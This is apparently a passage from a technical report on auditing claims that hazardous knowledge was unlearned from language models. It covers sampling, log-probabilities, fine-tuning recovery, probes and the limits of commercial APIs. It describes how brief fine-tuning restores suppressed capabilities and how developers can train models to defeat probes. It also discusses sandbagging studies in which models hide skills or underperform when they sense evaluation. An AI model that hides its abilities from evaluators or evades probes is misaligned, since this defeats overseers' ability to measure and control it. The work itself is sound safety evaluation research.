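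| Model | Leakage in 1 answer | Leakage in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the material | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never taught the material | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The second row matters most for interpreting the others. A model that had never seen the material scored 0.622 when allowed 128 attempts, presumably because many of the answers are guessable. Leftover knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain all of NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745. With 128 attempts, NPO scored 0.123 above the never-taught model, while the original model scored 0.264 above it. By this measure, a little under half of the original advantage survived.

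RULE-GradDiff scored far below the never-taught model. A model that was simply ignorant would sometimes guess correctly, so a score this low suggests that training taught the model to avoid the right answers, which is compatible with suppression. The researchers treat the low score as success, and a user would get less out of the model. But an assessor checking for removal should look for a score close to that of the never-taught model and be suspicious of one far lower.

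The sampling settings also affected leakage. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed almost constant as the researchers drew more answers, even at a temperature of 1, but with top-p at 1 it grew even at a low temperature. An assessor who cannot control these settings may be sampling from a narrow range of answers without knowing it. A developer can also narrow the range through training. Scholten and colleagues proposed training the model to give less varied answers on the forget set and found that this reduced leakage. In the TOFU test by Reisizadeh and colleagues, however, NPO with this addition leaked slightly more than plain NPO at 128 answers (0.764 against 0.745).

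Repeated sampling works badly on multiple-choice questions because someone guessing blindly among four options has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in 10 tries. The assessor should instead look at how often the model chooses each option. A score at chance can also mislead. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, a model treated with NPO scored 26 per cent at every setting. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added an "I don't know" option, the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time, and when they asked for free-form answers, it produced gibberish. The unlearning had damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Harmless questions in the same format would help an assessor spot this damage.

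### Reading a rare answer's probability

Sampling is a slow way to find rare answers. If the model gives the correct answer once in 10,000 tries, 100 samples have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. The assessor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With access to token probabilities, the assessor can read the answer's probability from a single query.

For that query, the assessor supplies the question and the correct answer, and the model computes the probability of each answer token given all the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.002, 0.1 and 0.5, the product is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Services usually return the natural logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, which the assessor adds instead of multiplying. In this example, they are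 about −6.2, −2.3 and −0.7, for a total of −9.2.

In this example the first token is the main obstacle, and the rest of the answer follows fairly easily. Reisizadeh and colleagues saw the same pattern in unlearned models. Greedy decoding never picked the first token of the sensitive answer, but once sampling did, the model became much more confident about the tokens after it. Checking each token's probability separately can therefore reveal knowledge that the low probability of the whole answer hides.

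This check requires probabilities for tokens that the assessor chooses. Full logits cover the whole vocabulary and also let the assessor calculate how often an answer would appear at any temperature or top-p. Many services return only the log-probabilities of the token the model wrote and a few of the most likely alternatives. If a service lists 20 alternatives and the first token of the correct answer ranks fiftieth, the assessor learns only that its probability is no higher than the last listed token's. The assessor can put the first token in the prompt and check the next one, but this gives away part of the answer.

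Scoring token probabilities works better for facts than for skills, because the assessor must already know the correct answer. Thousands of different programs may exploit the same software flaw, so for a task like that it is still better to run the model and test what it produces.

### Studies that score known answers

Tiwary and colleagues compare the probabilities a model gives to known answers before and after unlearning. For each answer, they subtract each token's log-probability under the unlearned model from its log-probability under the original, then average the differences. A gap of 6 means the answer's tokens are about 400 times less likely on average. They then measure how well this gap separates material the developer meant to delete from material it meant to keep. Of 11 unlearning methods they tested on TOFU, three failed to separate the two.

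Training the models to widen the gap itself, with 6 as the target, fixed this and raised the separation scores of those three methods by more than 0.30, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That helps with the researchers' purpose, which is to give users evidence that a company acted on a deletion request. An assessor should see it as a warning, because a developer could get a high score by training on the same answers that the assessor will check. The assessor can guard against this by keeping the test answers secret and wording them differently from the forget set.

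*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows that a score of this kind also needs a reference. It examines a common test of whether a model responds differently to deleted records than to records it was never trained on. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen record from one group scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish the two groups. People often read 0.5 as proof of forgetting.

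Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. A sound test for memory of those 200 records should have given about 0.5 on the retrained models, but the averages across four combinations of model and data set ranged from 0.122 to 0.474. The test would have wrongly indicated that some of the retrained models remembered the removed records.

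In one combination, the average rose from 0.257 to 0.523 when the researchers replaced the comparison records with unused ones from the same source as the deleted records. The original comparison group had apparently been different from the start. An assessor should therefore match the comparison questions to the test questions in subject, difficulty and style, and try the test on a never-taught model before trusting it.

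Gulati and Wunder tried three unlearning methods on a combination where the test did work. To pass, a model had to score near chance, change mainly on the deleted records, and keep its performance on other text. No setting they tried produced a model that passed. Some models scored near chance only because the unlearning had damaged them generally. The study dealt with individual records added to small models. Repeating a frontier model's original training to remove a dangerous subject would cost far more, so an assessor will usually have to settle for a smaller or less closely matched comparison model.

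### When a low probability misleads

A model may retain an answer but tend to word it differently, so if an assessor scores one long sentence, any unusual phrasing lowers its probability whether or not the model has the information. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that TOFU's answers are full sentences in which only a short segment contains the information, so an assessor might score just that segment. Refusal training causes a similar problem because the model puts most of its probability on the opening words of a refusal, leaving little for any answer, right or wrong.

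Comparing the correct answer with wrong answers phrased the same way removes much of this effect. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of 20 wrong names 1 in 1,000,000. The right name is then 100 times as likely as any wrong one. If a model that was never taught the fact gives all 21 names about the same probability, the tested model has probably retained something. If the never-taught model also favours the right name, the question may contain a clue.

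Reasoning models pose a deeper problem because the probability of the answer depends on the chain of thought that the model writes first. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's chains of thought contain the right method, and the model then answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. After the other 99, it answers correctly 0.01 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is about 0.9 per cent, nearly all of it from the chains that contain the right method. If the assessor scores the answer after one of the other chains, the result is about 90 times too low. Scoring it with reasoning switched off could be just as misleading.

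To estimate the overall rate, the assessor has to sample many chains of thought and average the answer's probability across them. In this example, the assessor needs about 300 chains for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one good one. Token probabilities still reduce the noise, because they show how likely the answer is after each chain, not only whether it appeared. But they can't replace sampling here, although they can when a model answers straight away.

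### Which commercial services return probabilities

In late 2026, ordinary customers can't get token probabilities from several of the strongest models through the application programming interface (API), which lets their programs use the models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers, requests must leave out log-probabilities unless reasoning is switched off. Customers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't get log-probabilities from those last two. The same rule applies to temperature and top-p, so an assessor using Astra through the ordinary API can't adjust these settings to get more varied answers.

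Access to log-probabilities may be unreliable even where a service appears to permit it. On OpenAI's developer forum, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. They generally got the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for several alternatives often caused server errors. One user got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to a smaller version failed.

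Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, and a respondent on Google's forum replied that this was intended for all 3.X models. Reports on older models conflict. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in the first thread had lost them on 2.5 as well.

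Anthropic lists log-probability requests as "Ignored" in Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface. It also says that most unsupported settings produce no error message, so a program could run an entire test without collecting the intended data. A short trial request would reveal the problem before the assessor spends the budget on a full test.

These restrictions apply to commercial products. A developer can still compute the probabilities for an assessor on its own machines, though it may hesitate because log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. But an assessor who agrees to use "the standard API" may be unable to run any probability checks on the developer's most capable model.

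## Checks that retrain the model through a fine-tuning endpoint

With a fine-tuning endpoint, an assessor can give a model a little training, too little to teach it the missing subject, and test it again. If the score jumps, the knowledge was probably still in the weights and the developer had only suppressed it. Similarly, suppose a woman who seems to have lost her childhood Spanish takes a week of lessons about food. If the words for carpentry tools come back too, she must have kept some memory of them, because the lessons didn't cover those words.

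### Running the test

The assessor first measures baseline scores on the subject that was supposed to be removed and on ordinary tasks such as general knowledge and conversation. The ordinary tasks help show whether a low score on the removed subject could come from general damage to the model. If the developer can supply the model from before the removal step, the assessor runs the same tests on it.

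Next, the assessor chooses the training data, which can be general text unrelated to the subject, harmless material from a neighbouring field, or some of the removed facts, with others kept back for the test. General text is the easiest to handle safely and gives the clearest evidence if the score rises, but it may be too weak to restore any of the removed knowledge. Training on some of the removed facts is a stronger test, but the assessor and the developer then have to agree on how to store and use the hazardous data.

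A training step processes one batch of examples and adjusts the weights once, so 16 steps with batches of eight use 128 examples. The assessor might record the score after 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 steps, and repeat the series at several learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights. Several rates are needed because training changes almost nothing if the rate is too low and may wreck the model if it is too high.

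The test questions must not overlap with the training data, even in different words, and there must be enough of them to keep the margin of error small. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested on 157 questions at a time and averaged two runs, which left a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points. If removal lowered a model's score by 40 points, a 5.5-point error would change the share of that loss recovered through retraining by about 14 percentage points.

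Finally, the assessor gives exactly the same training to the model from before the removal and to a never-taught comparison model.

### What 16 steps of training brought back

Che and colleagues tested many ways of removing a capability from a model against many ways of restoring it. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, and used eight unlearning methods to suppress the hazardous biology covered by WMDP. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65.

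The evaluation used 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the input, using prompts written by people or found by automatic search. The other six changed the model. Two altered its activations while it ran, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. One fine-tuning attack used LoRA on general encyclopedia text, one used LoRA on biology papers, and one adjusted all the weights on biology papers. No fine-tuning run took more than 16 steps or used more than 128 examples.

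Fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points on the biology test for every unlearning method that had largely preserved the model's general abilities. In one setting, a single fine-tuning step on a batch of 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

The researchers also compared fine-tuning with input attacks, which used only text. For each model, they compared the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned it on biology papers with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then supplied its own attacks, which most of the research team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65 models.

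For a model that users can reach only through text, attacks on the model's internals, such as fine-tuning, gave useful but modest extra information. Che and colleagues used a model's results on four attacks to predict how badly it would do under the worst other text attack. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were text attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include attacks on the model's internals. An assessor who has already run several good text attacks would therefore learn somewhat more about text attacks from fine-tuning, and a great deal more about what a customer with a fine-tuning endpoint could do.

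The count of 65 models makes the evidence look broader than it is, because all of them were derived from one small model and the eight checkpoints from each method are closely related. The study doesn't show how many steps would undo unlearning in a frontier model, which is far larger and may have gone through unlearning methods that no outsider has seen.

### Working out the recovered share

The published scores are enough to calculate how much of the lost capability each kind of attack won back. The original model scored 0.70 on the biology test, where guessing gives 0.25. After unlearning by representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, it scored 0.26. The best text attack raised that to 0.28 and the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 0.66:

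recovered share, best text attack = (0.28 − 0.26) ÷ (0.70 − 0.26) ≈ 5 per cent

recovered share, best attack on internals = (0.66 − 0.26) ÷ (0.70 − 0.26) ≈ 91 per cent

An assessor with only text access would have seen the model's behaviour barely change under five kinds of attack. Representation rerouting also had the highest overall score of the eight methods, 0.96 out of 1, on a measure that rewards lost biology knowledge and penalises lost general ability. That measure uses scores from before any attack, so representation rerouting ranked first even though someone could almost entirely reverse its effect.

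The table gives the same calculation for five of the methods. RMU disturbs the activations in some layers when the input concerns the forbidden subject. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set while still doing well on other text. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks to help it resist real ones. ELM stands for "erasure of language memory". The last column gives a score for conversation, which was 0.78 for the original model.

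| Method | Score after unlearning | After best text attack | After best attack on internals | Share recovered by text | Share recovered through internals | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% | 91% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% | 102% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 18% | 70% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% | 93% | 0.13 |
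| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 19% | 0.12 |

The "Best attack on internals" column gives the best result from all six attacks, so an assessor with only a fine-tuning endpoint might not reach every figure in it, although fine-tuning was especially effective. ELM's figure is 102 per cent because the attacked ELM model scored 0.71, slightly above the original model's 0.70. The same attacks also raised the original model to 0.71. An assessor can avoid shares above 100 per cent by attacking the original model in the same way and using its resulting score as the ceiling.

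TAR's apparent success in this group is weak evidence about models that people would use, because nobody would release a model this damaged. Even the best of the six attacks on its internals raised its biology exam score by only 8 points, or 19 per cent of what it had lost. But its conversation score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, and the researchers found that it struggled to write fluently. A model broken in this way can look robust because it fails the biology exam for the same reason that it fails everything else.

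However, damage to a model does not always prevent the capability from being restored. The gradient-difference model was damaged almost as badly, with a conversation score of 0.13, and still recovered 93 per cent. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back the supposedly forgotten facts. If retraining fails on a damaged model, an assessor could first fine-tune it on ordinary conversation until it writes normally, then try to restore the capability.

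### Does retraining reveal knowledge or teach it?

If a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the developer can object that the assessor taught it biology. A model that had never seen the subject would improve too, so the rise would not show that any knowledge had remained after the removal.

The objection has some merit for the experiments of Che and colleagues, because the runs with the strongest effects used biology papers, including some from the forget set itself. A single training step on 64 examples seems unlikely to teach a model enough to raise its score on a broad exam by 25 points, but to measure how much the training taught, an assessor has to change the training data or add a comparison.

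One way to avoid teaching the model the answers during the check is to train it on unrelated material. If a model regains its biology knowledge after training on text about railways and medieval kings, the text can't have supplied the answers, so they must have come from the weights. This holds even if the training mainly repaired the model's ability to handle exam questions. The assessor still has to search the text for overlap, since a general source such as an encyclopedia has many articles about biology. If the model doesn't regain the knowledge, that is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in models and found that fine-tuning on a different subject did little to bring the hidden skills back.

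Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to meet the objection more directly. They define removal in terms of what the weights give away. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and a model trained there. If unlearning has fully removed the date, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which of the two worlds a model came from. In symbols, with θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

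I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to get the facts out.

The test uses facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, split at random into five groups of 157. The developer applies the unlearning method to all five groups. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on four of them, or 628 facts, and tests it on the fifth. Since the training facts don't reveal the answers in the fifth group, a correct answer there must come from information still in the weights or from luck. Fine-tuning may recover the unseen facts by undoing a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind.

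The researchers did this with event dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP from which they had removed skill questions and questions that shared information. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and kept only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, so most of the information was still there.

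An assessor shouldn't compare this 88 per cent with a recovered share, because it is one accuracy divided by another and so gives credit for guessing. If the original model scores 70 per cent after retraining and the unlearned model scores 62, the ratio is 89 per cent. But a model that knew nothing and guessed among four options would score 25 per cent, for a ratio of 36 per cent. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores gives 37 out of 45, or 82 per cent. The correction doesn't change the conclusion in this example, but someone could easily mistake a low ratio, such as 36 per cent, for surviving knowledge.

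Deeb and Roger also ran the comparison with a model that had never been taught the facts, using names and birth years they had invented at random. After retraining, the model's highest accuracy on the unseen birth years was 31.2 per cent, against about 25 per cent for guessing. Part of that small excess may come from reporting the best result across several learning rates and passes through the data. As they had intended, the retraining taught the model hardly anything about the test questions.

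The researchers also taught the birthdays to a second model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. RMU still left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery ratio for the other two methods was below 35 per cent. The researchers suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more shallowly and are easier to erase than facts from a model's original training. If so, unlearning tests that use invented material, such as the fictitious authors in TOFU, may make a method look more effective than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

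They also tried to defeat their own test by building a model that hid the birthdays of particular people while still giving those of others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35 per cent, and retraining quickly raised it back to 83 per cent. They still expect the test to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because unlocking some facts would then not unlock the others.

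The design also suits facts much better than skills. An assessor can't split the ability to write exploits into two unrelated halves, because training on one half improves the other. For a skill, the assessor has to use a comparison model that was never taught it, like the English-only model that Lee and colleagues used for Korean, even if the only one available is smaller.

The amount of training needed to teach a skill sometimes matters more than whether the skill was removed. If 200 examples teach a dangerous skill to any capable model, a developer's claim of removal may be true, but a customer with a fine-tuning endpoint can still train the skill into the model the same day. The assessor should then report how few examples were needed, along with the finding that the comparison model learned just as fast.

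### Trying the method on models with a known secret

If an assessor fine-tunes an ordinary model and the capability doesn't appear, they can't tell whether the model lacked it or the fine-tuning failed to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a known hidden skill. They trained each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

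Most of the models had about 7 billion weights, and the tasks included programming, mathematics, finding errors in programs and answering exam questions. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. The multiple-choice exam required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. An assessor using a test like WMDP may therefore need to budget for a similar number.

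When the researchers fine-tuned a model on demonstrations from one area of mathematics, its performance in the other areas also recovered. The result was usually similar for a model with separate passwords for separate subjects, though its locks were weaker to begin with. An assessor may therefore be able to train on the harmless parts of a locked subject and test on the rest.

When the demonstrations came from an older, weaker model, the fine-tuned models did better than that model but often stayed well below their hidden ability, however many examples they saw. This is a serious problem for frontier models, because a model might be better at some task than any person or model available to demonstrate it, and the assessor would then have to train it on work worse than it can already do.

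If nobody can demonstrate the task but somebody can recognise a correct result, the assessor can train the model with rewards instead. Greenblatt and colleagues had the model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the skill at programming and at finding errors, provided the locked model already succeeded occasionally. The results were worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at the subject and so produced too few correct answers to reward.

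There is good reason to doubt that these findings carry over, because a password lock is a simple rule that Greenblatt and colleagues add at the end of training, and fine-tuning may simply remove it. To check this, they trained very small models with the lock in place from the start. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many examples as it did for models that had acquired the lock later. The researchers did not try to simulate a developer who deliberately makes a system resist fine-tuning.

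Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) later also studied elicitation with password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training recovered hidden skills in models built from a 70-billion-weight Llama. But it raises the same concern that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning about their situation. The study used only ten test models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often the method would work.

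Researchers have since made harder test models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a method succeeds on an easily unlocked model more because the model is weak than because the method is strong, and trains models to stay locked under both prompting and further training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) includes a model that has no password and instead learned through rewards to perform badly whenever a cue suggests it is being evaluated.

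An assessor can use the same idea to check their own procedure. Before the real test, they could hide a harmless skill in a copy of a similar model, or ask the developer to do so, and see whether their fine-tuning recovers it. If it doesn't, then failing to recover the dangerous capability is very weak evidence that the capability has been removed. If it does, the assessor has some reason to trust the procedure, at least against locks of that kind.

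### Searching over settings

Fine-tuning can also fail because the assessor picked the wrong learning rate. Deeb and Roger tested a published model whose developers had used a method called RepNoise to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They tried many more learning rates and training lengths than in their other tests, and reached accuracy as high as they got from fine-tuning the original model. An assessor who had tried only two or three settings might have reported that the model resisted fine-tuning.

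*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of search systematic. It cites a review which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. *TAMPERBENCH* attacked each of 21 open-weight models in nine ways, with 40 trials of different settings for every pair of model and attack. It counted a result only if the altered model had lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a general-knowledge exam.

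All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack. Scores ranged from 0 for refusing a harmful request to 1 for a full, specific and convincing answer, and each model scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it. Five of the models had extra defences, including versions of representation rerouting and TAR.

These tests concern refusal training, so they don't show whether unlearned knowledge comes back. Answers are scored on how specific and convincing they are, so a model with no knowledge of chemistry could score well with a wrong answer. An assessor checking a removal claim needs questions with known correct answers, or a task with a checkable result.

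The limit on lost ability does carry over. Hossain and colleagues found that without it, attacks can produce models that score as harmful but may be too damaged to give anyone practical help. The limit keeps such models from being counted as successful attacks, much as a baseline on ordinary tasks helps avoid mistaking general damage for successful removal.

### How commercial endpoints fall short

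During 2026 it became much harder for an outside assessor to do all this with an ordinary OpenAI customer account. In May, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it. In July it shut out those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to create new fine-tuning jobs.

The service never covered OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists only three versions of GPT-4.1, while its *Changelog* in late 2026 names GPT-6.2 as the latest model. GPT-4.1 and the models customers have fine-tuned from it will stop working on 14 January 2027. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model available for fine-tuning by rewards, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026)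 reports that OpenAI shut that model down in October.

Google has slowly moved in the other direction. In the spring of 2026, customers could not yet fine-tune any Gemini 3.x model, and one asked on Google's forum when they could (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). By June, Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite as available for fine-tuning, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). The "Pro" model on that list was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. An assessor who wants to test a removal claim about a company's strongest model may find that the endpoint accepts only a smaller or older one. The developer may not have applied unlearning to that model, or the unlearning may have had different results.

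Screening can also obstruct these checks. After each job, OpenAI tests the retrained model in 13 categories of harmful content, one of which covers instructions for illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers fail. Developers have good reason to do this, since a criminal could use the same service, but it makes the endpoint most likely to withhold a retrained model when the assessor's test has succeeded. OpenAI tells the customer which categories failed, so a block would suggest that the model had become willing to write such material, but the assessor could not check whether the material was correct. Hossain and colleagues also note that providers screen the training data, so they may reject the assessor's file before any retraining takes place.

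OpenAI allows batches of up to 256 examples and up to 50 passes through the data, according to its technical reference, *Create fine-tuning job*. An assessor could therefore reproduce the single-step run of Che and colleagues by uploading 64 examples, setting the batch size to 64 and asking for one pass. Tracking the score during training is harder, because OpenAI keeps checkpoints only from the end of the last three passes. The assessor may need to run a separate job for each measurement.

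Comparing the tested model with one that was never taught the capability is harder still. OpenAI lets customers multiply its learning rate by a chosen factor but not set the rate itself. The assessor can try a range of factors, but can't be sure of giving the same training to a comparison model running somewhere else. The cleanest solution is for the developer to put the tested model, its version from before the removal and the comparison model behind the same endpoint.

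The customer also has to choose among the provider's training methods and can't supply a loss function. OpenAI's reference lists three methods: copying example answers, learning to prefer one answer over another, and earning rewards from a grader. The grader can be the customer's own program, so this last method would suit a skill with checkable results quite well. For facts, the exact form of the loss can matter, and the provider chooses it. Deeb and Roger computed the loss on the answer's letter alone, on the letter and the answer, and on the whole text including the question. They recovered the most hidden information with the whole text.

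For models whose weights are public, these difficulties mostly disappear. Google Cloud offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1, according to its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. The cloud company Crusoe fine-tunes open-weight models on a customer's data and returns the resulting weights, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). An assessor with a modest budget can use these services to test a claim that a capability has been removed from an open model, and anyone who wants to restore the capability can use them too.

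If the developer of a closed model won't offer a private fine-tuning endpoint, the assessor could ask for a description of the unlearning method, apply it to an open model and retrain that model. This would show whether the method tends to suppress a capability or remove it, but not how thoroughly the developer applied the method to the model that customers use.

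## Checks that need activations or full weights

Fine-tuning can bring a capability back without revealing where in the model it survived. An assessor who can read a model's activations can look for leftover knowledge directly, and one who can change them can test whether the model would still use it. An assessor with the weights can do both and also retrain the model by any method for as long as the budget lasts.

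### Reading activations with a probe

A linear probe is a small formula that predicts something about an input from the activations it produces. Suppose a developer says it removed a model's knowledge of a branch of biology, and an assessor wants to know whether the model can still tell true statements about that branch from false ones. The assessor writes 1,000 short statements, half of them true, and runs each through the model. At a chosen layer, the model represents the last token of each statement as, say, 4,096 numbers, which the assessor records with the label "true" or "false".

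A fitting program then looks for 4,096 multipliers, written w, and a constant, b, that make this formula come out high for true statements and low for false ones:

probability that the statement is true = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

h is the list of activations, and w·h is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its own multiplier. The formula gives 0.88 when w·h + b is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2.

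The assessor fits the probe on 800 of the statements and tests it on the other 200. The separate test is needed because a probe with 4,096 multipliers can nearly always sort 800 statements perfectly, even if their labels are random. The assessor repeats this at other layers and on a comparison model that was never taught the material. If the probe gets 85 per cent of the test statements right in both models, it is probably relying on wording or general biology. If it gets 85 per cent right in the unlearned model but 55 per cent in the comparison model, the unlearned model has probably kept some of what it was meant to lose.

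*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used probes on a model that had been made to unlearn the Harry Potter books. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), probing extracted the knowledge at comparable rates from this model and the original.

### Information that the model cannot use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer. It doesn't show that the model can use that information, because the probe itself extracts the answer from the activations, and the model may have no later step that does the same.

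*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a probe can find information in a model's activations that has no effect on the model's output. A model multiplies its last layer's activations by an output matrix to get a logit for every token. Suppose a change in the activations adds 5 to every logit. With two possible tokens, logits of 2 and 0 become 7 and 5, and the probabilities stay at 0.88 and 0.12, because only the difference between the logits matters. If the model stored an answer as a shift of this kind, a probe could read it, but the answer would never affect what the model writes.

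In their notation, S is the sensitive information, R the last layer's activations, C the text so far and Z the next token. The letter μ stands for the average shift that S causes along one direction in the activations, and ε for how strongly a shift in that direction changes the logits relative to one another. Their two results are

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ) ÷ τ²)

where I is mutual information, Var(μ) and N(μ) are two measures of how widely μ varies, and τ² is the variance of the noise along the same direction. Since ε appears only in the first line, setting it to zero stops all leakage into the output and leaves the information in the activations untouched. The proof assumes a simple kind of noise that is independent of the subject, and it establishes only that such a model is possible.

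To test whether real unlearning leaves this kind of residue, the researchers trained larger probes. For each layer, they copied the model's output matrix and trained the copy to produce written answers from that layer's activations. They trained on 80 per cent of the questions about the deleted material and tested on the rest.

One question about a set of news articles asked what year a television presenter hosted a certain party. The correct answer was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights answered 2004, but the decoder three layers before the end produced 2005. Models unlearned with two other methods answered 2001 and 2000, and the decoder again produced 2005.

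On hazardous biology questions from WMDP, three methods (RMU, SimNPO and NPO) had almost eliminated harmful content from the model's ordinary answers, but the decoders still recovered a substantial amount. RMU had cut multiple-choice accuracy the most, to 31.2 per cent, against 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO, and it had held up well against linear probes in its developers' own tests. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues elicited free-form answers from the model's middle layers, RMU leaked considerably more than the other two.

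These decoders may have learned some of the answers during their own training. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the output matrix has about 131 million numbers, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe described above. One test set had 400 questions about 20 invented authors, so if questions about the same author were in both the decoder's training and test data, it could have learned details from one question and used them to answer another. Repeating the procedure on a model that was never taught this material would show how much this matters.

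A developer can also train a model to defeat probes. Reisizadeh and colleagues did so with PARS, which repeatedly trains decoders on several layers and then changes the model so that they fail. On the invented authors, leakage within 64 sampled answers fell only from 84.3 for the original model to 73.7. On the news articles, the model's score for reproducing deleted text dropped from 56.3 to 0.9, then rose to 26.8 after fine-tuning on a small part of the material. The same fine-tuning raised NPO's score from 0.3 to 41.5, so PARS helped, but a good deal of the deleted text could still be recovered from the model that resisted the decoders. The paper also claims larger gains over rival methods than its results table supports. An assessor should ask whether the developer trained against probes because, if so, a probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence of removal.

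Even a genuine positive result from a model's activations may show knowledge rather than a skill. A model that can sort true statements about a virus from false ones may be unable to plan an experiment with it. Someone who can only send text can't do harm with knowledge the model cannot express, but someone with the weights could train their own decoder to read it or try to reconnect it to the output.

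### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

Each layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers of the same length, so an assessor can take the list from a middle layer and multiply it by the output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. It involves no training, so the developer can't object that the assessor taught the decoder the answers.

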